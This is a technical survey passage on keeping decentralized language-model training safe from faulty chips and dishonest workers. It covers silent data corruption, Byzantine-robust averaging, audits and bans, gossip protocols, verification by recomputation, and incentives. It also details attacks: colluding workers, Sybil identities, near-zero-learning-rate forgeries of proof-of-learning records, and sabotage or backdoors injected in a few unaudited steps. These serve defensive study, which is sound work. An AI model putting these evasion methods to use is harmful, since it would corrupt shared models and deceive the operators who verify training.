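Training software that saves a checkpoint of the parameters every 500 steps loses at most 500 steps of work in a crash. But suppose a worker starts sending false values at step 10,200 and the operator notices a problem at step 14,000. The last seven or eight checkpoints already contain the damage, and the newest clean one is from step 10,000. The operator doesn't know when the false values began, so they don't know which checkpoint to restore, and old checkpoints may no longer exist. If the same worker rejoins after the restart, its false values will damage the model again.

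Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that their paper models crashes but "does not consider nodes who might deviate from the protocols described". They note that such a node could stop a model from learning by sending random activations, and that a practical system would have to deal with this. But they are wrong to call work on training language models with Byzantine nodes "non-existent". Since 2021, researchers had been training language models without a trusted server among workers that send false gradients, and since 2023 they had studied corrupted activations in pipelines.

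### Wrong numbers from defective chips

Honest participants can send false values if their hardware is faulty. A failing processor often stops or reports an error, but sometimes it returns a wrong number and keeps running. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it counts as a Byzantine fault. The usual cause is a hidden defect that shows up only at certain loads or temperatures, or after long use.

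In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. Some had been healthy until they were used for training. Ma and colleagues paired each defective machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data and with calculations in exactly the same order. Two healthy machines gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference had to come from corruption.

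They first compared the output of each part of each layer, replacing the defective machine's results with the correct ones each time so that errors could not build up. On the worst machine, almost 3% of the numbers from the forward pass through the attention layers were wrong, while three others made no errors in this test. Errors often came in bursts, and some wrong numbers were off by a factor of more than 100. The frequent comparisons left the processors partly idle, which probably made errors rarer than in normal use.

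The second test let errors build up within a training step and corrected the parameters afterwards. The error in a gradient was never more than 5.1% of the true gradient's length, and on the typical machine it peaked at 0.8%. Honest workers' gradients usually differ from one another by far more than this, so a robust average could not single out the defective machine. There would also be little to correct, because if one worker in 100 had the 5.1% error, the error in the average would be about 0.05%.

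Without any corrections, the parameters on the defective machines gradually moved away from those on the healthy ones. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps and then diverged quickly. But the training error stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machines, even on a machine that computed wrong gradients throughout, so an operator who watched only the training error would not have noticed the problem.

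Ma and colleagues also used the machines to fine-tune a language model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from a healthy machine. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a model trained on the same data in a different order. But on some machines, the training error jumped. When this happened in the middle of training, the model recovered. On one machine it happened near the end, and the finished model got every question in one test set wrong. In the earlier test, the worst gradient error on that machine had been only 0.4%, so a small error on most steps does not show that a machine is safe.

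In these experiments, a single defective machine did all the training for each model, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run with many healthy machines. The training runs were also short, and the sudden jumps appeared only in fine-tuning. However, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, produced brief jumps and lasting changes in the parameters with intermittent faults while training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch.

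### How often operators notice

Most recorded failures in large data centres are obvious when they happen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day record to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Operators had planned another 47 interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

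Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption, as Ma and colleagues note. That is one every nine days. Google's estimate for training its Gemini models is similar, at one event every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites both figures as evidence that silent corruption is now routine in large runs, and adds that training can trigger defects that factory tests miss. Both figures are probably too low because they include only errors that someone noticed. Meta's count, for example, would omit a chip that made small errors for all 54 days without interrupting the run.

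Meta's later figures suggest that these faults take a disproportionate amount of work. In a training job on about 32,000 processors, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to numerical problems, including silent corruption. This category is broader than the one for Llama 3, so the higher share doesn't prove that corruption has become more common. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

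ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, looks for signs of faults in its training metrics. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system recorded 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months on 9,600 processors. Implicit failures give no error signal and may come from software as well as chips. The system identifies them when the training error or the length of the gradient rises fivefold, by which time the fault has already affected the model.

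### Protection inside one machine

If an error causes a visible jump, the simplest remedy is to repeat the last step. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that this worked well for faults that come and go. If a chip makes the same mistake every time, the step would need to be repeated on a different machine.

Other methods protect the most vulnerable calculations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the forward pass do lasting harm mainly in the part of the attention layers that determines how strongly each word affects the others. They repeat that calculation and use safeguards that need less computation elsewhere. On two models with roughly 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, training stayed close to normal despite injected errors and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

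Meta runs the same short training job on many servers and looks for any whose results differ. Ma and colleagues tried checksums, extra totals that should reveal a faulty multiplication, but these did not detect the errors reliably. They concluded that repeating calculations may be the best way to find such errors.

Volunteers' machines probably need such protection more than servers do. Ryabinin and Gusev point out that home computers lack many of the reliability features of servers, and nobody routinely tests them between training runs. Safeguards that run on the contributor's own machine can catch an honest volunteer's defective chip, but a dishonest volunteer can disable them and report that every check succeeded.

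## From 2021: averaging among strangers without a trusted server

A volunteer can disable the safeguards on their own machine, so other machines have to check its work. In the robust averaging methods of 2017 to 2020, a server that everyone trusts receives every worker's full gradient and does this checking. Systems such as Moshpit SGD have no such server, and their workers do the averaging themselves, so a dishonest machine may be applying the robust rule.

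### When a worker does the averaging

In a butterfly all-reduce, each worker cuts its gradient into as many slices as there are workers. Worker 1 averages everyone's first slice, worker 2 averages everyone's second slice, and so on. Each worker then sends its result to all the others. With 16 workers and a model of 18 million parameters, each worker averages about 1.1 million numbers. Each worker sends about twice the size of its gradient and receives the same amount, however many workers take part.

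A dishonest worker can ignore the slices it receives and return any numbers for its sixteenth of the model. Replacing the average with a median would not help, because the same worker would compute the median. The worker can also send different results to different workers, so that their copies of the model differ and, from the next step on, they compute gradients for different parameters.

Classical agreement methods can solve this. As *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) points out, workers in a fully connected network with known time limits can first agree on the whole set of gradients. Each worker then applies the same robust rule to that set and gets the same result. But every worker has to receive every gradient, as each copy of a replicated server would, and home connections are far too slow for that.

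### Commitments and checks

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues found a more efficient way in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021). They kept the butterfly all-reduce but made it possible to check every worker's calculations afterwards. All workers have the same public dataset, and a public seed (a starting number for a random-number generator) determines which examples each worker processes at each step, so any worker can repeat any other's calculation.

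At each step, every worker computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of each slice of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The hashes commit a worker to its gradient before the worker knows whether anyone will check it. Workers sign their broadcasts, and the group bans anyone who signs two contradictory ones.

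The workers then exchange slices and compare them with the hashes. The worker in charge of a slice combines all the versions of it by centered clipping, which limits how far any one version can shift the result. The worker repeats the calculation until the result stops changing, then broadcasts a hash of the result before sending the result itself. If it sends someone a different result, the hash won't match.

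The group still has to check that the result is correct. When centered clipping has finished, the clipped differences between the submitted values and the result add up to zero. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50 and a clipping radius of 0.5, the final result is 0.925. The clipped differences for the four honest values total 0.5, and the one for the false value is −0.5. If the worker in charge announces 0.5 as the result, the clipped differences add up to 1.4 instead of zero.

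A real slice may contain millions of numbers, so broadcasting all the differences would take too long. Instead, the workers jointly draw a random direction, and each broadcasts one number per slice, the inner product of its clipped difference with that direction. These numbers add up to zero if the result is correct. A wrong result would almost certainly give a nonzero sum, because the errors would have to cancel exactly along a direction nobody knew when the worker in charge committed to its result.

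Accomplices can still broadcast false numbers that bring the sum back to zero. The worker in charge has their slices and should notice, but it won't report the false numbers if it is also dishonest.

### Random audits and bans

Audits catch this kind of collusion if the attackers can't predict who will be audited. To make the choice random, each worker picks a random string and broadcasts its hash, then reveals the string only after all the hashes have arrived. The workers combine the strings into a random number, which is unpredictable if at least one worker chose its string honestly. An attacker who dislikes the result can force a new draw by refusing to reveal its string, but the other workers then ban it.

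The random number also selects one or more validators. A validator skips its next gradient and recomputes another worker's last calculation, including the numbers that worker broadcast. Clipping limits the damage attackers can do in one step, and these audits keep them from continuing for long.

A validator that finds a discrepancy accuses the worker publicly, and everyone else then repeats the calculation. If the accusation is correct, they ban the worker and anyone who covered for it; if it is false, they ban the accuser. A dishonest validator can approve an accomplice's false gradient, but it cannot choose which worker it checks.

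Some misconduct leaves no public evidence, such as a worker withholding a slice from a single partner. The partner can then have that worker removed without proof, but must also leave the run. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that this can only reduce the attackers' share, because each removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest worker. For example, seven attackers among 16 workers would become six among 14.

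The argument depends on honest workers never missing a deadline. If a volunteer's connection fails and an honest partner reports it, the run loses both honest machines. Seven attackers among 16 workers would then make up half of the remaining 14. Ordinary crashes could therefore eliminate the honest majority that the protocol needs.

More than half of the machines must be honest, though no particular one has to be, and broadcasts must reach every honest worker. Contributors can't use private data, because others must be able to repeat their calculations. Recomputed gradients must also match exactly, since even a tiny difference changes the hash, so a volunteer with a defective chip would look like an attacker.

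The data added by the broadcasts grows with the square of the number of workers but does not depend on the size of the model. With 330 workers, one 32-byte hash for every pair comes to about 3.5 megabytes, and the protocol needs a few such sets. By comparison, the slices of a model with 8.6 billion parameters would total tens of gigabytes.

Because the group eventually bans attackers, their effect on a long run fades. Let ε be the gradient length that training should reach, σ² the noise in the gradients, n the number of workers, δ the share of attackers and m the number of validators. Apart from constants, the number of steps needed is at most

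1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + n²δσ²/(mε²)

The middle term comes from ordinary noise, and the last comes from the attackers. Halving ε multiplies the middle term by 16 but the last only by four, so for a small enough ε the attackers' term is negligible. In Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for momentum and clipping, the attackers' term is δσ²/ε⁴, which grows as fast as the ordinary noise term as ε shrinks.

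This proof assumes that extreme gradients are rare, which is often untrue for language models. Gorbunov and colleagues have a version for that case, but its guarantees require a convex error function, which neural networks do not have.

### Seven attackers among sixteen

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them dishonest. The seven behaved normally for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them, usually within 150 steps. The attacks included reversed gradients multiplied by 1,000, wrong labels, outdated gradients, and both 2019 attacks that use gradients that are hard to distinguish from honest ones.

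With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except the small shifts of Baruch and colleagues. Recovering reliably from those required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. Attackers that struck only every tenth step lasted longer but did less damage at their peak. For comparison, Gorbunov and colleagues tried centered clipping, the median and the geometric median on a trusted server without audits, and these failed against most of the attacks. Without attackers, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

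The second set of experiments trained ALBERT-large, the 18-million-parameter language model from the Moshpit SGD test, on 16 cloud machines. Seven of them attacked, starting at step 1,000 or step 5,000, and one machine served as validator at each step. Some attacks raised the training error sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch. In a run with 64 machines, 31 of them dishonest, and four validators per step, the group banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps. Training caught up with the attack-free run after about 150 steps. Clipping took less than 3% of the time per step normally and less than 4% during an attack. Validation also occupied a sixteenth of the workers at each step.

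The language-model tests left out both hidden attacks from 2019 because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange among themselves at every step, which was hard to run efficiently. A determined attacker might accept the delay. The machines had links of about one gigabyte per second, nearly 30 times as fast as a 300-megabit home connection. None of the experiments tested a backdoor. An attacker who waited until the last hundred steps might finish before the others banned it, and the model would have no time to recover.

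### What a newcomer has to prove

In the basic protocol, the list of workers can only shrink, so Gorbunov and colleagues propose a trial period for newcomers. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes signed hashes of them, but its gradients don't count toward the average, and it can't validate or take charge of a slice. It becomes a full member after randomly chosen validators have approved its gradients T times. A single wrong or missing hash leads to a ban, even for full members. The group accepts at most half as many newcomers as it has full members, and the rest wait in a queue.

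This makes it expensive to maintain false identities. Suppose an attacker has two identities but only enough computing power for one, and computes the first identity's gradient with probability p and the second's otherwise. The expected number of identities that pass is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

With T = 10 and p = 0.5, this is about 0.002. Putting all the computing power into one identity guarantees that it passes. Every identity must also keep passing for as long as it takes part, which fixes the weakness Douceur found in tests taken at different times. A fast enough processor can still support several identities.

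Gorbunov and colleagues call the trial period a heuristic, and their proofs do not cover it. It works only if attackers control somewhat less than half of the total computing power, because they can approve one another without doing the work and use the time they save to support more identities. A banned attacker can also return under a new name after another trial, so the trial has to be long enough for the model to recover before then. In experiments with almost half the workers dishonest, a tenth of the training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. With about a fifth dishonest, a hundredth of the training time was enough for the model to recover.

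In a 40-day run, a trial lasting a tenth of the run takes four days. During that time, a newcomer must not miss a step, and its work does not improve the model. At a daily failure rate of 20%, the highest that Ryabinin and Gusev expected, only about 41% of honest newcomers would complete the trial. The rule works much better for institutions with reliable servers than for the volunteers who most need open admission.

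Jia and colleagues' reputation system admits newcomers more readily, counting a new identity's updates from the start at half the weight given to an identity with a perfect record. If 100 established participants have reputations close to 1 and an attacker adds 100 identities with equal amounts of data, the new identities get about a third of the weight in a round that includes everyone. The new identities have much less influence in votes on whether to adopt a new model. In Jia and colleagues' Sybil test, 84.2% of decisions were correct when voting power depended on reputation, compared with 62.8% when it depended on computing work and 47.6% when it depended on money deposited.

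### Workers that reach only their neighbours

Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol requires every worker to be able to reach every other. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) studies networks in which workers communicate only with their neighbours. In ordinary gossip averaging, each worker repeatedly replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. If a path connects every pair of workers, all their parameters approach the overall average.

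ClippedGossip limits how far each neighbour can pull:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + sum over neighbours j of Wᵢⱼ × clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)

Here xᵢ is worker i's model and Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives neighbour j. The clip function shortens any difference longer than τᵢ to that length. Each worker starts from its own model because any of its neighbours could be dishonest. Suppose a worker holds 1.0 for some parameter, its neighbours send 0.9, 1.2 and −50, and all four values have a weight of a quarter. Plain gossip gives −11.7, while ClippedGossip with τᵢ = 0.5 gives 0.9.

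An attacker can send each neighbour a different value, so the damage depends on how much weight attackers have in honest workers' averages. One attacker with links to everyone can do more harm than many attackers whose links carry little weight.

Network bottlenecks make the problem worse. Suppose two large groups of honest workers, A and B, are connected by a single link, and each also has a link to the same attacker. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In the first case, everyone in B also holds 0, so the true average is 0, but the attacker pretends to connect A to another group like B whose members all hold 1. In the second case, everyone in B holds 1, so the true average is 0.5, and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, from one group that holds 0 and another that holds 1, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A single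 attacker can do this however many honest workers there are. A shared list of everyone's signing keys would expose the imaginary group, but workers that know only their neighbours have no such list.

He and colleagues measure how well the honest workers are connected by the spectral gap γ, which is 0 if their network falls into separate parts and 1 if all of them are connected directly. One round of plain gossip shrinks their disagreement to at most 1 − γ of its previous size. If δ is the largest share of weight that attackers have in any honest worker's average, and ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differ, training with ClippedGossip and worker momentum reaches an average squared gradient length of about

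δζ²/γ²

apart from constants, provided δ is small compared with γ². In one test network, two tightly connected groups with a single link between them, γ was 0.0154, so the bound was about 4,200 times as large as for a fully connected network. One extra random link raised γ to 0.0286 and lowered that factor to about 1,200. He and colleagues therefore recommend adding random links. They consider a γ of 0.35 with 10% attackers safe.

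Older robust rules can fail at a bottleneck even when everyone is honest. In an experiment by He and colleagues, workers on one side of the bottleneck had images of the digits 0 to 4, and workers on the other side had images of 5 to 9. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, models in the first group reached only 50% accuracy, because the single update from the other side looked like an outlier. ClippedGossip did about as well as plain gossip. On better-connected networks with nine or ten honest workers and two attackers, ClippedGossip did best against all the attacks, followed by the geometric median.

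He and colleagues also designed an attack to keep honest workers apart. Suppose a worker holds 1.0 and its two honest neighbours hold 1.2 and 1.4, all with equal weights. An attacker that sends 0.4 brings the average back to 1.0, so the worker does not move toward its neighbours. Clipping at 0.5 weakens the attack, but the worker still moves only to 1.025. In tests on the two-group network, the models got much worse as the attackers' share of the weight grew, and the two groups drifted toward different solutions.

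Later work has improved on ClippedGossip. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) give an upper limit on the number of attackers that any such method can withstand. Their rule, CG+, reaches this limit, unlike ClippedGossip. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) proposes new clipping rules with tighter guarantees.

Gossip needs no server, and not every worker needs a majority of honest neighbours, but there must be a path between any two honest workers that avoids the attackers. Nobody audits or bans workers, so attackers can keep attacking throughout the run. The paper by He and colleagues does not address Sybil attacks, although an attacker with more identities could acquire more links. Each worker sends its whole model to every neighbour at every step. With ten neighbours and 8.6 billion parameters, that is about 172 gigabytes, five times as much as in a butterfly all-reduce.

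### Averaging in larger language models

Gorbunov and colleagues' audits are harder to do when the model is split into pipeline stages. A worker that holds one stage computes its gradient from activations and activation gradients it receives from other machines, so a public seed and dataset are no longer enough to repeat that worker's calculation by itself. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who trained language models of up to four billion parameters, check the signals between stages, not the averaging within a stage.

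*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a design for training language models, has two workers compute each average. It divides a layer's weights into as many slices as there are pairs of workers and gives each pair one slice. If the two results differ, at least one is false, though the comparison does not show which. Two colluding workers can still agree on a false result for the slice they share. If ten of 100 workers collude, they control both copies of 45 slices out of 4,950, or 0.9%, compared with 10% in an ordinary butterfly all-reduce. The duplication doubles the amount of data each worker has to average. It does not protect against workers submitting false weights, because these affect both copies equally.

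Avraham and colleagues let only the operator's own machines do the averaging, so contributors can't falsify the result but have to trust the operator.

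## From 2021: checking a contributor's work by repeating it

A robust average has to tolerate differences between honest workers' gradients, so it can miss a small shift that a recomputation check would expose. In this check, a verifier, a trusted machine that checks other machines' outputs, repeats the worker's computation from the same parameters and data. The two results should match. Gorbunov and colleagues' audits inside the all-reduce do this for single gradients. But repeating everything doubles the work, and honest machines often produce slightly different results from the same computation.

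### A record of the training run

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check a whole training run after it has finished. During training, the worker saves the model's parameters every k steps. For each step, it also records which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The hashes prevent the worker from inventing data later to fit a false record.

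The verifier loads one of the saved checkpoints, repeats the next k steps and compares its result W′ with the worker's next checkpoint W. It accepts the worker's version if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance. The verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks like a random starting point. Otherwise a cheat could take someone else's finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim the whole run.

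To save work, the verifier repeats only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Honest training changes the model gradually, so Jia and colleagues expected a false record to contain large jumps. An epoch in their tests had 390 steps, so a verifier that checked five updates of ten steps each per epoch would repeat about 13% of the training.

The method was intended to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, and to let someone who gives work to untrusted machines check the results. Both uses require an honest verifier with access to the training data.

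### Why honest machines disagree

The tolerance δ is necessary because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

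A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel calculations and then combines the partial sums. Chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory do this in different orders. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, add that software versions and the way several processors share one calculation also matter. The healthy machines in Ma and colleagues' tests produced identical results because they calculated in the same order, but volunteers own many kinds of hardware.

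The differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and then tried to reproduce the run with the same starting parameters and batches. They measured the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.001 when they repeated a single step and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run of 78,000 steps, so the full copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings that make some operations repeatable reduced the full-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. These settings did not help on a larger network, ResNet-50.

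A verifier therefore has to check short stretches and start each one from the worker's own checkpoint, which gives a dishonest worker room to cheat. In the units above, the tolerance for one step must be at least 0.001, or honest workers would fail. Suppose a worker adds a shift of 0.001 in the same direction at every step. Every step passes the check, but the shifts add up to 1 after 1,000 steps if later training does not undo them. Independent rounding errors of the same size would add up to only about 0.03.

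### Forging the record

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training. They showed that if a forger worked backward from the finished model, each step would take at least as much computation as a training step. But a forger doesn't have to retrace the training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed how to make a false record with almost no computation. All seven inventors of the method worked on that paper.

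The forger has a finished model, perhaps a stolen one, and wants to claim the work of training it. He picks random starting parameters, places checkpoints along a straight line from there to the finished model, and claims to have used a learning rate of almost zero. If the line has a length of 1 and there are 1,000 checkpoints, neighbouring checkpoints are 0.001 apart. Suppose the verifier's tolerance is 0.008. When the verifier repeats the training between two checkpoints, the tiny learning rate leaves the parameters almost where they were, so the result is about 0.001 from the next checkpoint and well within the tolerance. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, this worked even against a verifier that repeated every update.

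Another attack exploits verifiers that check only the largest updates. If the verifier checks five updates per epoch, the forger computes five real ones with a high learning rate, which makes them large, and fills in the rest with points on a line. In the experiments, the verifier always picked the five real updates.

Fang and colleagues suggest making the tolerance proportional to the smaller of the recorded update and the verifier's update. In the example, the verifier's update is close to zero, so the tolerance is too, and the record fails. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop new ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that resists forgery as a problem for future research.

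The straight-line forgery is less of a threat to a shared training run, because the operator sets the learning rate and would notice one close to zero, and a contributor has no finished model to copy. Small shifts that fit within a tolerance are still possible.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If honest machines always produced exactly the same numbers, the verifier would need no tolerance. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built *Verde* on this idea. Most of them work at Gensyn, which develops software for decentralized training. Verde adapts refereed delegation, a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had developed for ordinary computer programs.

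A client gives the same training job to two workers. Each returns a hash of its final model, and if the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee has to find out which worker is wrong. The referee may be the client's own computer, which is too weak to repeat the training. But both workers started from the same parameters, so their results must have first diverged at a particular operation, and the referee needs to repeat only that one.

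Suppose the job has 8,000 steps and each worker has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all. The workers send the referee the hashes of these checkpoints. If the first seven match and the eighth does not, the error lies between steps 2,800 and 3,200. Both workers repeat those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee again looks for the first difference. They then repeat the 20 steps leading up to that difference, saving a checkpoint at every step. The referee can now identify the single step where the workers first differ, and each worker has repeated only about 5% of its training.

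More checkpoints mean less repetition but more storage. For a model with eight billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100, the workers would repeat only about 1% of the training but would need a few terabytes of storage.

One training step still contains many operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The workers repeat the disputed step and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, in a fixed order. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and settles the dispute in one of three ways:

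- If the workers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for proof that this input is part of the starting checkpoint or came out of an earlier operation on which they agreed.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats the operation.

Each checkpoint's hash also covers the operations of the step that led to it, so a worker cannot change its account during the dispute. The largest operations can be split into parts that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee does about a hundredth of the work needed to run the model.

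The client gets the correct result if at least one worker is honest, which is a much weaker condition than an honest majority. But if both workers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If the client picks two workers at random and an attacker controls 10% of the identities, both workers belong to the attacker about 1% of the time. This rises to 25% if the attacker controls half. Hiring a third worker lowers these figures to 0.1% and 12.5% but increases the cost by half. Arun and colleagues also warn against workers that may fail together, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

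### The cost of identical arithmetic

Verde works only if all honest machines round in the same way, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of common operations that always add numbers in the same order. When two tables of numbers are multiplied, each entry of the result is a long sum of products. RepOps lets the processor compute many entries at once but adds the terms of each entry one after another in a fixed order.

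This leaves some of the processor's capacity unused. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard software. DistilBERT is a language model with 66 million parameters, and the Llama model has about one billion. The T4 and the A100 are Nvidia processors with 16 and 40 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | T4 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Running DistilBERT | 74% | 84% |
| Training DistilBERT | 258% | 312% |
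| Running Llama | 218% | 58% |
| Training Llama | 374% | 67% |

Because two workers do the same job, training the Llama model takes about 3.3 times the normal computation on the A100 and 9.5 times on the T4. Arun and colleagues attribute the T4's poor result partly to its small memory, so volunteers' machines may well be closer to the T4. Their paper is inconsistent about the extra time for large multiplications alone, giving under 30% in the introduction and 60–70% on one processor in the results.

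The comparison also leaves out the memory and time that many training runs save by using two bytes per number. RepOps currently uses four, so a run that switched to it would lose that saving. Arun and colleagues describe an alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which calculates with extra digits and then rounds them away. Training takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the worker has to record how it rounded borderline cases, and the method fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

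Cryptographic proofs would make the second worker unnecessary. The worker supplies a short proof that it ran the right program, and anyone can check the proof quickly. But according to Arun and colleagues, producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

Another limitation, more important for decentralized training, is that RepOps guarantees identical results only when each worker uses a single processor. If many machines train one model together, they also have to add up their gradients in a fixed order, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checkpoint-based methods such as Verde ineffective against the pipeline attacks they studied.

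### Random audits

A cheaper approach is to repeat only a random sample of the work. If the verifier checks each step with probability a, the chance that it catches at least one of n false steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With an audit rate of 1%, the verifier has a 0.99 chance of missing a single false step. If the worker submits ten false steps, the chance of missing them all is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the verifier has only a 9.6% chance of catching the worker.

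| False steps | Caught at a 1% audit rate | Caught at a 10% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Audits work well against a worker that cheats constantly to save effort, but they often miss an attacker that needs only a few false steps. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps, the verifier would have to repeat about 26% of all the work. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks for pipelines because some attacks do damage within a few steps.

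The formula assumes that the worker must commit to its result before it knows whether it will be audited, and that every audit gives the right answer. If a tenth of the auditors secretly work for the attacker, a 1% audit rate is effectively 0.9%. Rounding differences can also make honest workers fail audits. Over 10,000 steps, an honest worker faces about 100 audits, and if honest work fails one audit in 100, the worker has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

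Pseudo-gradients make audits harder. If a run has only 100 exchanges, each after 100 local steps, an audit rate of 1% means about one audit per worker, and the verifier has to repeat 100 training steps for each audit. A worker that falsifies ten of its 100 pseudo-gradients escapes detection about nine times out of ten.

### What a deposit can deter

If a run pays its contributors, the operator can make up for rare audits with large penalties. Each worker leaves a deposit D and loses it after a failed audit. Let p be the payment for one step and c the amount a worker saves by faking the step instead of computing it. An honest worker earns p − c. A cheat gets the payment if there is no audit and loses the deposit if there is one, so it earns (1 − a)p − aD on average. Cheating is unprofitable if

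p − c > (1 − a)p − aD

which simplifies to

D > c/a − p

If computing a step costs 1 cent and the payment is 1.2 cents, the deposit has to be more than 98.8 cents at an audit rate of 1%, or more than 8.8 cents at an audit rate of 10%.

The required deposit also depends on when the operator pays. In this calculation, the cheat does not get paid for a step that fails an audit. If the operator instead pays at once and a worker fakes 100 steps before any audit, the worker saves $1 and has a 63% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit has to be at least $1.58. If the operator holds back the payment for all 100 steps until the audits are over and keeps all of it if any audit fails, the original 98.8 cents is more than enough.

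The formula covers only people who cheat to save money. A saboteur gains something outside the payment system, such as a backdoor or the failure of a competitor's model. If ten false steps are enough, the chance of losing the deposit is 9.6%, so a saboteur who deposits $10,000 loses $956 on average. Someone who values the damage at more than that will go ahead, and someone who doesn't care about money will do so whatever the deposit. A larger deposit would keep out honest volunteers who can't afford it.

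Banning a saboteur after the operator has used a bad update does not repair the model. To prevent the damage, the operator has to check each update before using it, but random sampling leaves most updates unchecked. In Verde, two workers compute each result, so an operator could wait for both hashes before using the result. Neither random sampling nor Verde detects false data that a contributor supplies.

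### Trusted hardware

Some processors can prove which program they are running. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement that identifies the program in a protected part of its memory. Others can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the protection works, the owner of the machine can't change the program or its numbers while it runs. Other machines can then accept the results without repeating any work, so rounding differences don't matter.

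The run then depends on the manufacturer and on the chip resisting tampering by its owner, who has the machine at home and can open it. Anyone who extracted a key could sign statements for programs that never ran, perhaps under many identities. The statement identifies only the program, so it does not reveal a defective chip that multiplies incorrectly or false data from the contributor. Requiring such hardware would also exclude many volunteers, since manufacturers have offered these features mainly for servers.

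### Checking generated answers

In reinforcement learning, contributors can send the model's answers, which are much easier to check than gradients. Language models usually go through this training after they have learned from ordinary text. The model answers questions, for instance in mathematics, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers takes a lot of computation, but they are short texts, so contributors with slow connections can take part.

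The operator has to know that a contributor used the right model. A contributor could run a smaller one because it is cheaper, or change the instructions the model receives. Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Prime Intellect, designed TOPLOC to detect both. It relies on checking an answer being much faster than writing one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to run again for each, while a verifier that already has the whole answer can process all the tokens in a single pass.

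After every 32 tokens the contributor's model generates, TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations from the last layer before the output. In a model with eight billion parameters, that layer produces 4,096 activations per token. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether it gets nearly the same 128 activations.

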